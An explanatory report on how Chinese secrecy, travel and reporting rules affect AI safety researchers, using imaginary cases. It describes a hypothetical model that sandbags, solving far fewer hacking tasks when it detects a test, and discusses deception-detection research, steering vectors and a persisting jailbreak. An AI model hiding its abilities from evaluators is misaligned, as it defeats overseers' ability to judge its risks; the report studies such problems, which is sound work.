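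Two other versions of the story are less reliable. The Globe and Mail article reported that Beijing had "prevented" senior AI engineers from travelling, when the engineers needed approval to travel. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that top researchers were being asked to surrender their passports to their employers, which is a different measure from applying to the authorities for permission. It also placed the DeepSeek passport case "earlier this year" (2026), but the case dates from March 2025. It called the passport requirement "in practice, an exit ban", which fairly describes the effect but is legally wrong, because no authority has to decide anything and border officers have nothing to enforce.

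On 28 September 2026, two weeks after Order No. 841 took effect, Bloomberg published a further report, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed. According to the report, officials had recently begun telling AI specialists about wider restrictions, which affected well-known founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed Beijing's permission to leave the country, even for a short trip. Two of the report's sources said government departments had already told several specialists about the rule on relatives. The sources also expected the list of restricted people to grow.

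The rule on spouses and children therefore affects only some families, who need permission to travel abroad. The headline of a article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), states that top AI experts "may not travel abroad", but the text explains that they must apply. The article also presents the rule on spouses and children as if it covered leading experts in general.

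The family rule cannot be an application of Order No. 841, at least on the published text, although the dates suggest a connection. Article 4 does not cover relatives, and it requires a breach by the citizen concerned. A ministry could perhaps use the older national-security ground against a particular spouse, arguing that an engineer whose family is abroad is more likely to follow. That would be a strained reading, and Bloomberg's sources apparently cited no law.

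Together, the reports are good evidence that some prominent people in private AI companies need permission to travel. Bloomberg returned to the story with new details after four months, and the restrictions are consistent with what officials have done openly on exports and investment. As of early December 2026, no report seems to have established how many people this affects, how often officials refuse, or what happens to someone who travels without asking. There also seems to have been no public case of a ban under the technology ground.

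### The Manus case

The best-known travel ban on named individuals in Chinese AI involved a business deal. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. According to Information Age, Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while regulators examined the purchase. China blocked the acquisition in April 2026.

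No legal basis for the travel ban seems to be public. Order No. 841 did not exist when the ban was imposed, so the most likely basis is the national-security ground in Article 12. Today the authorities could also consider the technology ground if they concluded that the founders had taken controlled technology to Singapore without a licence.

The Manus case shows that the Chinese authorities can still act against Chinese founders who return after moving their company abroad. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat ordinary staff, because they wanted to stop a specific transaction and the founders were essential to it. Some observers think Manus prompted Order No. 837, but Geopolitechs points out that neither the text nor the official explanation mentions any particular case. Officials also say the drafting took more than a year, which means it began well before they blocked the sale.

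### A safety researcher at a frontier company

These reports refer to founders, executives, engineers and researchers in general. None mentions safety researchers, but safety staff could be on a list without any journalist having noticed.

If officials choose whose travel to restrict by the importance of their work, most safety researchers are probably not near the top of the list. Someone who tests finished models usually knows less about how to build one than the people who trained it. But they may know what an unreleased model can do and how its safeguards fail, which officials worried about cyberattacks could consider just as sensitive. In a small company, one engineer may also both train and test models.

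Wu is an imaginary Chinese citizen who tests models for dangerous abilities at a private frontier developer in Hangzhou. The company does no classified work, and Wu holds no secrets. A university in London invites Wu to present a published paper in January 2027.

Wu can go under the published law alone. The talk contains nothing secret and transfers no controlled technology, and being an AI researcher is not a ground for an exit ban. Wu should state the purpose of the trip truthfully and keep a copy of the company's approval of the slides. The main risk is the conversation after the talk. If a British researcher asks how the company trains its speech model to refuse harmful requests, and Wu describes an unpublished method in detail, an official could call that an unlicensed export. The case would be rather weak, but Order No. 841 does not require the ministry to prove it in court before imposing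 a ban.

The company may be the bigger obstacle. If it keeps Wu's passport and a manager says that "the authorities" must approve the trip, Wu can ask which authority and whether it has issued a formal decision. If it has, Article 6 entitles Wu to written reasons unless an exception applies. If it hasn't, Wu has no decision to challenge, and the dispute is with an employer who can end Wu's career at the company. A rule that an official has only discussed with a manager is therefore harder to contest than an exit ban, even though it has less legal force.

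A secondment would need more preparation. If the company sent Wu to set up a testing team at a new subsidiary in Singapore, Order No. 837 would apply to the investment. Wu's tests are probably not on the catalogue, but the models the team tested might include restricted technology, and giving the Singapore staff access to the code could require a licence. It would be sensible to check before Wu leaves, since any ban would take effect the next time Wu came home and tried to leave again.

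A permanent job at a foreign laboratory is the hardest case. Song and Guan specifically tell companies to review the departure of employees who join overseas competitors. Wu has no post-employment secrecy period to serve, and could in principle resign, collect the passport and leave. But resigning would draw attention to what Wu knows just when the authorities had most reason to use the national-security ground. Bloomberg observed in September, according to InternetUA, that ambitious Chinese specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. For a safety researcher, leaving early would mean going before learning much about the models that most need testing.

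## Publishing research under secrecy review

A paper can reach foreign readers even if its author never leaves China, so the secrecy rules require some organisations and researchers to check texts before publication. Article 35 of the State Secrets Law requires state bodies and units to carry out a secrecy review of any information they plan to release. The 2010 version only required them to follow the secrecy rules when publishing, as NPC Observer's comparison shows.

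Article 42 of the Chinese government's implementing regulation also requires each organisation to name a body to do the reviews, set out how it works, and check material item by item before release. For an AI paper, the items might include the code, the test questions and the slides for a talk.

A private developer with no classified work is not a "unit" in this sense, so Article 35 does not bind it. If it accepted one classified contract, it would become a unit, and the article, read literally, would cover everything it publishes, including safety reports on its ordinary products.

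Article 29 of the Chinese government's 2015 rules on scientific secrets requires researchers who hold secrets to go through secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange. Article 34 puts a matching duty on the organisation that carries out a classified project.

A professor who holds no secrets does not have to apply for review under Article 29, but Article 30 still forbids anyone to include scientific secrets in open lectures, joint research, papers or online posts. It is less clear whether the professor's article counts as information that the university plans to release, which would bring it under Article 35. A cautious university can settle the matter by requiring review in its staff rules.

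### Who decides, and what they risk

A researcher's employer decides whether a paper can be published. The law and regulation set no deadline for the review, do not require the reviewers to understand the subject, and do not entitle the author to written reasons. If the reviewers cannot tell whether something is secret, the employer can ask the secrecy administration to rule, which can take about four weeks.

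Article 58 of the law appears to balance the reviewers' incentives, since both over- and under-classification can bring discipline if the consequences are serious. But Article 67 of the regulation adds a penalty only for leaks, and it does not require serious consequences. If a secret leaks because an organisation skipped the review or did it carelessly, the people responsible face discipline according to the gravity of the case, and possibly prosecution.

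Reviewers can also block a paper without classifying anything, by asking for another revision or not answering. Article 58 punishes wrongful classification, so it does not seem to penalize such delays. The regulation also offers rewards for protecting secrets and reporting leaks (Article 11), but none for correctly releasing a paper. An employee's secrecy record counts in the annual appraisal (Article 6).

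Universities want their staff to publish, which creates some pressure the other way. Most papers have no plausible link to state secrets, and reviewers presumably pass them quickly. The incentives matter more for a paper that looks slightly sensitive, such as one on how a model's safeguards fail. Authors may also avoid such topics before any review. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that uncertainty about what is secret would increase self-censorship.

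An author whose paper is refused has little recourse, and all of it depends on the employer's goodwill. Only an organisation can formally dispute a classification, and it has nothing to dispute if the paper was refused without being classified. The author can ask the reviewers which passages are the problem and offer to cut them. If another body classified the material, the employer can suggest that this body declassify it (Article 22 of the regulation).

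### One paper, reviewed twice

Sun, an imaginary researcher at a Beijing university that holds some state secrets, has a method for detecting when a language model is lying. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Sun asks a model the same questions twice, telling it to answer honestly the first time and to lie the second. He compares the activations, finds a pattern that separates lies from honest answers, and uses it to flag lies in answers to new questions.

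The paper *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) studies strategic deception in models that reason step by step before answering. It builds on "steering vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a concept such as truthfulness. Researchers can use them both to detect deception and to change what the model does. A reviewer could therefore worry that publishing a method for detecting lies would also show readers how to make a model lie.

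**On a public open-weight model.** Sun holds no secrets at this stage, and his university reviews the paper under its staff rules. The model can't be classified because it is already public. The method is new, so it could still be classified, but it has little connection to national security. The reviewers would probably clear the method, the results and the code. They might question a list of prompts that makes a popular Chinese model deceive its users, since harm to the country's reputation is one of the grounds for classifying scientific work.

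Researchers might also have to consider export rules. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Once Sun has lawfully published the paper, officials can no longer classify the method.

**On a classified model.** Suppose Sun holds a secret-related post and first develops the method on a highly secret model in a ministry's project. When he gets a result that may need classifying, he must protect it and report it to the university's science secrecy office. The university then decides which parts take on the project's classification, and these would almost certainly include a table showing how often the model lies.

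Sun cannot simply delete that table and send the rest to a journal. Under Article 27 of the regulation, excerpting or quoting secret content needs approval, and the excerpt keeps the original's classification. It would be safer to start again on an ordinary computer with an open-weight model and write a new paper from those results.

| Part of the work | First developed on an open-weight model | First developed on a classified model |
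|---|---|---|
| General method | Publishable | Perhaps, if it reveals nothing about the secret model or project |
| Results on public models | Publishable | Probably, if Sun produces them separately |
| Code | Publishable | Perhaps, if he rewrites it |
| Results on the classified model | None exist | Secret |
| The fact that the project uses the method | Does not arise | Possibly secret |

The last row comes from Article 19 of the 2015 rules. Under that article, the secret uses of a scientific result can also need protection. If the ministry decided that Sun's method was part of the project's technical route, which can also be secret, he could not publish anything about it, even with results from public models. He would have a better case for publishing a general statistical technique than one that depended on an unusual feature of the secret model.

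Even if the university lets Sun publish the method, the paper may be misleading. Suppose the method catches 95% of the public model's lies but only 40% of the secret model's. The secret model is more capable, so readers would most want to know about the failure, but Sun could not report it. If he published only the good result, other developers might rely on a test he knew to be weak. He could add a general warning that the method may fail on stronger models, but readers would probably take it for the usual caution at the end of a paper, so an honest researcher might prefer not to publish at all.

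If Sun had published the method before joining the project, it would have stayed public, and only his later results would have been secret. A safety programme that wanted to keep its methods open could therefore ask its researchers to first develop them on open-weight models and publish them. This would take some extra time, and it would not work for problems that appear only in the most capable models.

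### Credit for work that nobody can read

A researcher's career depends on publications, so the 2015 rules try to protect people whose work is secret. Under Article 38, when employers consider scientists who helped develop a scientific secret for prizes, commendations or professional titles, they may not let the secrecy count against them. If secrecy keeps a paper out of open journals, the employer must assess its quality objectively and fairly.

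This protection is sensible and should help someone who stays at the same institution. A university could promote Sun to professor based on a secret paper if it could find assessors allowed to read it. The more tightly the project restricts access, the fewer people can read it, and some of them will be his own colleagues or managers.

The protection has other gaps. Article 38 lists awards and titles but not hiring or research grants, and it sets no penalty for an employer that ignores it. The article cannot bind a foreign university. It also does little for a researcher whose paper is delayed in secrecy review, because the employer can say that secrecy has not yet prevented publication.

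Patents give researchers limited credit for classified inventions. Article 39 bars patent applications for top secret inventions. If an invention is highly secret or secret, the body that classified it can approve an application for a "secret patent". An ordinary patent requires declassification first. A secret patent names the inventor, which could help with an internal promotion, but outsiders cannot look it up.

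Formal rules also cannot replace the reputation researchers gain when other people use their work. If a team in Canada publishes the same lie-detection method a year later, it will get the citations, and Sun may not be able to mention that he had the idea first. Graduate students who write classified theses have the same problem at the start of their careers, when they have no earlier publications to show. Secrecy may hurt AI safety researchers more than weapons engineers, who can spend a whole career among employers with access to secret work, because most AI safety jobs are still in open research.

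### The COVID-19 publication review

In 2020 the Chinese government required central approval for research papers on the origin of COVID-19. The notices that have become public did not rely on classifying the papers as state secrets.

On 24 February, a laboratory at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention issued an internal notice setting up new approval procedures, citing "important instructions" from President Xi Jinping. In early March, the State Council put all COVID-19 publications under a special task force. Its notice covered universities, companies and research institutes and was marked "not to be made public", according to the Associated Press, which obtained a copy.

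A further notice from the education ministry, dated 7 April, divided the papers into groups. The strictest procedure applied to papers on the origin of the virus:

1. The university's academic committee approved the paper.
2. The education ministry's science and technology department received it and passed it on.
3. The State Council task force vetted it.
4. The university heard back, and only then could the authors submit the paper to a journal.

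Academic committees handled most other COVID-19 papers themselves, and had to consider both their academic value and whether the timing was right. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* reports that the notice also centralised the release of news about vaccine research.

The public learned of the notice because Fudan University in Shanghai posted it online. CNN's *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research, amid US-China row on virus origin* reports that when the network rang the contact number, an education ministry official confirmed that the department had issued the notice and said it was "an internal document". Fudan's page disappeared a few hours later. A geosciences university in Wuhan also posted and then removed a similar notice.

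It is therefore well established that the instruction existed, but its effect is harder to measure. *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (Silver and Cyranoski, 2020) found that some researchers and university managers had never heard of it. Alice Hughes, a conservation biologist at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, said that the academy and then the science ministry had cleared her paper within 72 hours. She had seen no major effect on publication and thought that vetting would stop sensational, inaccurate studies. But her paper was cleared in early March, before the April notice, and she was speaking only about a week after the notice, which was too soon to judge its effect.

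Later evidence is more worrying. Kang, Cheng and McNeil (2020) reported in *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins* that very little research on the coronavirus's origin had become public by December 2020, although the government was funding such work. Gregory Gray, an American epidemiologist who oversaw a laboratory in China, did not know whether the data were inconclusive or officials had suppressed them. The Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen said that scientists had looked and found nothing. Both explanations may be partly true, and outsiders cannot count the papers that authors never submitted.

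Scientists who published on the virus also ran into trouble with the authorities, and officials barred others from travelling to conferences, according to *Toxic*, a 2024 Associated Press investigation. In 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic data from the Wuhan market and then removed it. A former official said that the head of a CDC institute had to retire because of the release. A New York Times review of more than a dozen retracted papers, described by the Indian news site ThePrint, found that China had revised or suppressed research on early cases. One of the papers was a joint Chinese and American paper from February 2020, so pressure on authors began before the April notice.

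The government could impose a similar review on AI safety papers within weeks by issuing an internal notice, without changing the secrecy law, but that does not make it likely. Research into the virus's origin bore on who was to blame for a pandemic, and a paper on detecting lies in language models has no comparable political significance. A study showing that a state-backed AI system had caused a serious accident would be a closer parallel.

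### What laboratories publish now

Chinese researchers publish openly on subjects that a classified programme might restrict. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory released an assessment, about 100 pages long, of roughly 20 Chinese and Western models, according to the newsletter Import AI. Its conclusions were similar to those of Western laboratories.

Sun's imaginary paper would join an active public literature. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, from 2025, includes Chinese papers on deception by AI models and on "unlearning", which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. *AI Safety in China #23* covers work measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026, lists new papers on deception by agents and on automated ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Later that year, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays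 out AI agent threats* covered interpretability research. Official testers also recognise deception as a subject, since the think tank CAICT added it to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

Companies disclose much less about the dangers of their own models. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists more than ten published tests of biological and chemical risks for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. Some of this gap may exist because companies never ran the tests. Several people Graylin and colleagues met in China argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing.

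The divide does not simply follow nationality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) found major gaps in what two American companies, xAI and Meta, and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, disclosed about their risk assessments. The next edition cited here, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), gave failing grades for overall safety to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

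Commercial secrecy also seems to be growing. According to an analysis by Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much leading developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. The analysis also reports that developers continue to disclose less about training data and model size. Competition between companies could explain this even without state secrecy laws.

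Classifying companies' internal test results would remove fairly little from public view, since Chinese developers have published safety results for so few models. Classifying the models themselves would be a larger loss, because outsiders could no longer test them. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the independent laboratory Neo Research found that a three-year-old trick for bypassing safeguards still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The laboratory didn't need DeepSeek's test records because it had access to the model.

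Classification would also be harder to reverse than a company's own decision to withhold its work. Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed but apparently returned to an open release with the next version, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. A company can change course like this whenever its commercial interests change. Companies also sometimes have to disclose information. When Z.ai and MiniMax filed to go public, their filings gave outsiders a new view of how they describe safety. A state secret can stay classified for ten years or more, even if the company would prefer to release it.

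The change would probably affect universities most. They host most of China's key AI safety groups and have less commercial reason than companies to hide their results. Their researchers could still publish most of their papers if they kept working on open-weight models. But if the best models were available only inside a classified programme, researchers would have to choose between studying those models and publishing freely.

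## Raising safety concerns inside and outside the system

A researcher who cannot publish a worrying result may still be able to warn a superior, a regulator, the national leadership or the public. Warning any of them is lawful in principle while the work is unclassified. Once it is classified, warning the public is illegal, and whether the researcher can lawfully warn the others depends on who has permission to know the secret.

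| Act | Unclassified work | Classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a superior | Lawful | Lawful if the superior has permission to know the secret |
| Reporting to a regulator | Lawful, and a few laws protect the person who reports | Lawful only if the official has permission to know, and through a secure channel |
| Writing to the leadership | Lawful | Lawful only through people and channels approved for material at that level |
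| Going public | Lawful, subject to rules on trade secrets, software flaws and false information | Unlawful, with no exception for warnings |

### Telling a superior

Secrecy law does not limit what an engineer at an ordinary AI company tells a manager, but the manager may not have to do much in response. *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS, says that listed companies and enterprises run by the central government must have internal reporting systems. This requirement does not cover many private AI developers. Senior managers who ignore a report could breach their duty of diligence, but any compensation would go to the company or its shareholders.

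An engineer who wants to raise a safety concern about a classified project first has to check who may hear it. Article 21 of the State Secrets Law, as reproduced by NPC Observer, requires an organisation to keep the circle of people who know a secret as small as the work allows, and to name them individually where it can. Seniority alone does not put anyone in the circle. Someone outside the circle who needs the information for work must get approval from the organisation's principal head or someone the head has chosen. Any rules the original classifier set on widening the circle also apply. A company's head could therefore keep a classified finding from the company's safety director.

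### Reporting to a regulator

Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, allows anyone to report "acts endangering cybersecurity" to the internet regulator, the telecoms authorities or the police (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). An attack on a network by a model that has broken out of its test environment would probably qualify, but a model's ability to carry out such an attack is harder to describe as an act.

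The Chinese government's 2023 measures on science ethics review are better suited to AI safety concerns. Organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside. The committee takes complaints and can suspend or stop a project it has approved (Articles 5 and 19). Anyone may also complain to the organisation or to the responsible authorities (Article 46). The organisation normally carries out the investigation, but if the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the body above it investigates instead, or the provincial science department if there is no such body (Article 49).

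These complaints must concern a violation, such as starting a project without approval or faking the application. A project that followed the rules but produced a dangerous model may therefore give no grounds for a complaint. But the project's leader must tell the committee promptly when the ethical risks may have changed (Article 20), so hiding a dangerous test result would arguably be a breach.

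Ten government departments added measures specifically for AI in April 2026. Reviewers must consider whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and organisations must keep a channel open for reporting violations. The internet regulator opened its own reporting page in June, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a Special Reporting Area*, but the page is part of a campaign against irregularities in AI applications and seems meant for consumers.

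None of these rights to report overrides secrecy. The 2023 measures leave matters involving state secrets to the secrecy rules (Article 3). Article 29 of the State Secrets Law bans state secrets from private communications and from networks without approved protection, so researchers cannot report them through a hotline or web form. The science commission of China's Central Military Commission co-issued the 2023 measures, which suggests that the drafters expected ethics review to reach some sensitive research. How an ethics committee would work inside a secret project is not public.

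### Writing to the leadership

Internal reports, or neican (内参), are written for officials rather than the public. They come from journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, universities, think tanks and ministries. An expert typically drafts a short memo, the employer's policy office edits it and sends it upwards, and staff in a Party or government office decide whether a leader should see it. If the leader writes a comment in the margin (批示), the ministry responsible normally has to respond. Some universities reward authors whose memos receive one.

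An internal report can be blunter than a journal article because it embarrasses nobody in public. But many people can drop or soften it on the way up, often without telling the author. Researchers can also write to the authorities directly. Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise any state body and to complain about officials' misconduct, and the Party's constitution lets members take complaints as far as the Central Committee.

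Some internal reports are classified, so this system can carry a warning about a secret model. But everyone who edits or forwards the warning needs permission to know its contents. The author cannot post it directly to Beijing, because Article 28 of the State Secrets Law forbids sending classified material by ordinary mail or courier.

### Going public

An employee who publicises a danger in an unclassified model may face a claim for breach of contract or for disclosing trade secrets. If the warning is untrue, the police can treat it as a rumour. According to CMS, serious cases of defamation carry up to three years in prison.

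Disclosing information about a classified model can bring criminal penalties for leaking state secrets. Neither the State Secrets Law nor its implementing regulation contains a public-interest defence. The closest provision is Article 4 of the law, which requires publication of matters that other laws or State Council regulations require to be public. Article 5 of the regulation forbids organisations to classify such matters. But no Chinese law seems to require developers to publish tests of dangerous abilities, and Article 4 does not authorise employees to publish what their employer unlawfully withholds.

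A defendant could try the general defence of necessity in Article 21 of the Criminal Law, which covers people who had no choice but to cause harm in order to protect the public or others from a danger already under way. The defence might cover a leak about a model that was attacking a hospital's network, but probably not a leak about a model that might do so after its release next month. In the second case, a prosecutor would point to the officials whom the defendant could have told instead. No Chinese court seems to have accepted this defence for a leak of state secrets in a published case.

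### Protection against retaliation

China has no unified whistleblower law, as CMS explains, so protection depends on the subject of the report.

- **Secrecy.** The secrecy authorities must accept citizens' reports of suspected breaches of the secrecy rules and protect the lawful rights of those who report (Article 61 of the Chinese government's implementing regulation). This mainly helps someone who reports a leak.
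- **Cybersecurity.** Departments that receive a report under Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law must keep the person's identity secret and protect their rights.
- **Workplace safety.** Article 54 of the Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers, or cut their pay, for reporting safety problems at work or refusing dangerous orders. It exists to prevent industrial accidents. An evaluator could try to invoke it, but a model that might harm strangers after release is a long way from an unsafe mine.
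- **AI ethics.** The 2023 measures and the 2026 AI measures provide for complaints but do not seem to protect the people who make them.

General labour law also prohibits retaliation, but the penalties are small for a large AI developer. According to CMS, the labour authorities first order the employer to correct the violation, then fine it 2,000 to 20,000 yuan if it ignores the order. Criminal law sets heavier penalties for state officials who abuse their power to retaliate, but that offence does not cover ordinary company managers.

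People in other industries have stronger incentives to report safety problems. In May 2025, China introduced rewards for insiders who report unsafe drugs and medical devices, and market regulators can pay up to one million yuan for reports of major violations, including some involving the safety of industrial products. Nothing comparable seems to be in force for frontier AI, although the legal scholars' draft AI law would protect whistleblowers.

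California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides specific protections for raising concerns about risks including autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The difference between America and China is smaller for classified work, because a state law cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets, and the federal Espionage Act has no public-interest defence either. However, American intelligence employees can take some classified complaints to designated recipients, including inspectors general and, under certain conditions, congressional committees. China's published rules do not name an equivalent recipient for AI researchers with security clearance.

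### Disputing the classification

Only organisations can formally dispute a classification (Article 26 of the implementing regulation), so a researcher has no formal way to argue that the finding should never have been secret if their employer wants to proceed with the model.

Even an employer willing to object could make matters worse for a while, because the highest secrecy level claimed by any side applies during the dispute. If a university argues that a result is not secret and the ministry responds that it should be top secret, fewer people can discuss the danger than before the university objected.

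An individual researcher may also be able to report a wrongful classification to the secrecy authorities as a suspected breach of secrecy rules and claim protection under Article 61. Article 67 of the regulation includes failure to classify matters lawfully among such breaches, at least when a leak follows. Under Article 50 of the law, the authorities must tell an organisation to correct a classification they find improper. This reading is untested, and it gives the researcher no right to a decision.

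Successfully challenging a secrecy classification would not stop the project, because the secrecy authorities decide whether information is secret and have no evident power to decide whether a model is safe.

### An evaluator and a model that hides its abilities

Suppose Gao works for a private company testing a highly secret model under a ministry contract. Gao gives the model 50 hacking tasks. It solves four when the instructions mention an evaluation, and 31 when the same tasks look like routine maintenance. The model seems to be hiding its abilities when it detects a test, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. The project head thinks the result is a quirk of the wording and wants to deliver the model on time.

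The result fills in details of a secret project, so Gao has to treat it as highly secret too. The table lists the people Gao might tell, roughly in the order a cautious person would approach them.

| Recipient | Is it lawful? | What Gao risks |
|---|---|---|
| Project head and teammates | Yes, if they may know the test results | The head may move Gao to other work |
| Head of the company | Yes, if in the circle, which is very likely | A reputation for going over a superior's head |
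| Ethics committee | Only members who have approval to know | Delay, and pressure from an employer that also runs the committee |
| The ministry's project officials | Yes, if in the circle | Dismissal for going around the company |
| Another regulator | Only with approval to widen the circle | Without approval, discipline or prosecution |
| National leadership | Only through an approved classified channel | The memo may go back to the ministry that it criticises |
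| Secrecy authorities | Yes, about a breach of secrecy rules, by secure means | They may take no interest in the model itself |
| Gao's spouse or private lawyer, or an outside AI expert | No, without approval | Discipline or prosecution |
| Journalists or the public | No | Prosecution, with no public-interest defence |
| A foreign scientist | No | The heavier penalties for supplying secrets to foreigners |

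The ministry's officials are probably Gao's best hope. Whoever commissions classified work must supervise it throughout, so they have a clear reason to know that the test results are unreliable. But they may also have promised their own superiors a finished model.

Gao cannot consult a lawyer freely, which is a serious handicap. A lawyer without permission to know the result can explain the rules in general, but Gao cannot describe the result to ask whether a particular disclosure would be legal.

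Some of Gao's options reveal nothing to anyone new. Gao can put the result in the classified project file, ask the project head for a written decision, and refuse to sign a report stating that the model passed. If the company delivers the model without that signature, the ministry may ask why. Gao could also propose a quick test that would settle the disagreement, such as rewording the instructions in 20 ways and checking whether the gap remains. Proposing a test is more likely to persuade a sceptical project head than a general warning about deception.

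### The reprimand of Li Wenliang

The best-known Chinese case of a suppressed warning did not depend on classification. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS linked to a local market. He wanted them to take precautions. On 3 January 2020 the police summoned him and had him sign a letter of reprimand accusing him of making untrue statements that seriously disturbed social order.

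Li had misidentified the virus, which was a new coronavirus related to SARS, but he was right that it was dangerous. He caught the virus and died on 7 February. After a public outcry, China's National Supervisory Commission, which investigates officials, sent a team to Wuhan. On 19 March it reported that the letter was improper and that the police had not followed correct procedure. Wuhan's police withdrew the letter the same day, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers. In April the provincial government named Li a martyr, an official honour.

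Ai Fen, who ran the same hospital's emergency department, had reported a worrying laboratory result to the hospital and also sent it to another doctor. By her account, the hospital's inspectors then reprimanded her harshly for spreading rumours. Reporting to her superiors did not protect her once the information had also reached colleagues.

The authorities took 76 days to correct the injustice to Li, and he died before they did. The correction also depended on publicity, because Li had posted the letter online and millions of people knew his name. An evaluator in a secret project could not expect that kind of support, since the public would never learn what the warning was about.

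China's 2025 revision of its infectious-disease law protects people who report a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a false alarm. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar rule because early evidence that a model has a hidden ability is often ambiguous.

### Software flaws and the penalty on Alibaba Cloud

The rules on software vulnerabilities may be a closer precedent for AI safety staff. Three Chinese authorities issued them on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A product's maker must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rules also restrict who may collect, sell or publish information about flaws. The two-day deadline still applied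 in 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

The first well-known test came within three months. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that a huge number of programs use. On 24 November 2021 he privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain it. The ministry learned of the flaw only on 9 December, from a third party, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

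Later that month the ministry suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing cyber-threat information for six months. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker first is normal practice in the industry, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP noted. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time, SCMP reported. Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* quoted experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies.

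It is unclear which rule Alibaba Cloud broke. The two-day duty falls on a product's maker, and Log4j belonged to Apache. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, considers two possible grounds, the new rules and a clause in Alibaba's contract with the ministry's platform. A source told the researchers that the contract was more likely. Either way, the ministry punished a company whose engineer had roughly followed good practice.

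The penalty did not stop Chinese researchers from reporting flaws. Scott and colleagues compared who was credited with finding flaws in the products of Microsoft, Red Hat and others before and after the rules took effect. They found some effect on the supply of research, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. They had less than a year of data from after the change, and a count of flaws does not show whether the ministry heard about them first.

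Some flaws in AI models, such as a bug that lets an attacker take over an AI agent, may come under the same rules. Sandbagging fits these rules less well because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a weakness in its code. Companies may also have to report failures in operation. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* describes separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025.

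Prompt reporting to the government is not always good for safety. Scott and colleagues note concerns that agencies with early access to flaws use them for attacks. If Gao reported that a model was secretly very good at hacking, some officials might see a useful weapon rather than a reason to delay.

### Silence or a more candid hearing

People who favour classifying dangerous AI work can argue that it makes it easier for experts to give honest advice. An expert with security clearance can show officials the whole result, including attack details that nobody should publish, and officials can admit a problem without embarrassing the country. In March 1986 four senior scientists, several of them veterans of China's weapons programmes, wrote privately to Deng Xiaoping about foreign advances in technology. Deng endorsed their letter within two days, and it led to a major state research programme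 known as 863.

This is good evidence that trusted scientists can reach top leaders quickly, but weaker evidence about safety warnings, because the four asked the state to do more research, which is easier to accept than a request to stop. Evidence of successful warnings inside secret programmes may also remain classified, so the public record probably understates how often they work.

During the SARS outbreak of 2003, secrecy rules delayed a warning to hospitals even though experts had reported candidly through the proper channel. Chinese rules at the time treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health authorities announced it. In late January, experts sent Guangdong province's health bureau a report marked top secret about the new pneumonia. For three days nobody with authority to open it was available, according to Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist who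 reconstructed the episode.

The secrecy rules set deadlines for reporting leaks but none for telling anyone that a secret project has become dangerous. An organisation that discovers a leak must report it within 24 hours, and local secrecy authorities then have another 24 hours to pass the report to the national administration (Article 61 of the Chinese government's regulation).

The evidence that researchers would stay silent is stronger, but less directly relevant than it first appears. Li and Alibaba Cloud got into trouble over unclassified information, so their cases mostly show that officials dislike warnings that bypass them. Officials would presumably dislike such warnings at least as much in a secret programme, where the person giving the warning would also have fewer allies.

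Much would depend on whether the circle included anyone who would not be harmed by bad news. Article 21 would let the ministry include an independent testing team from the start, with a secure line to a leader who had no stake in the launch date. Gao could then report the sandbagging result to that team without the project head's permission. The published rules do not require a ministry to set one up.

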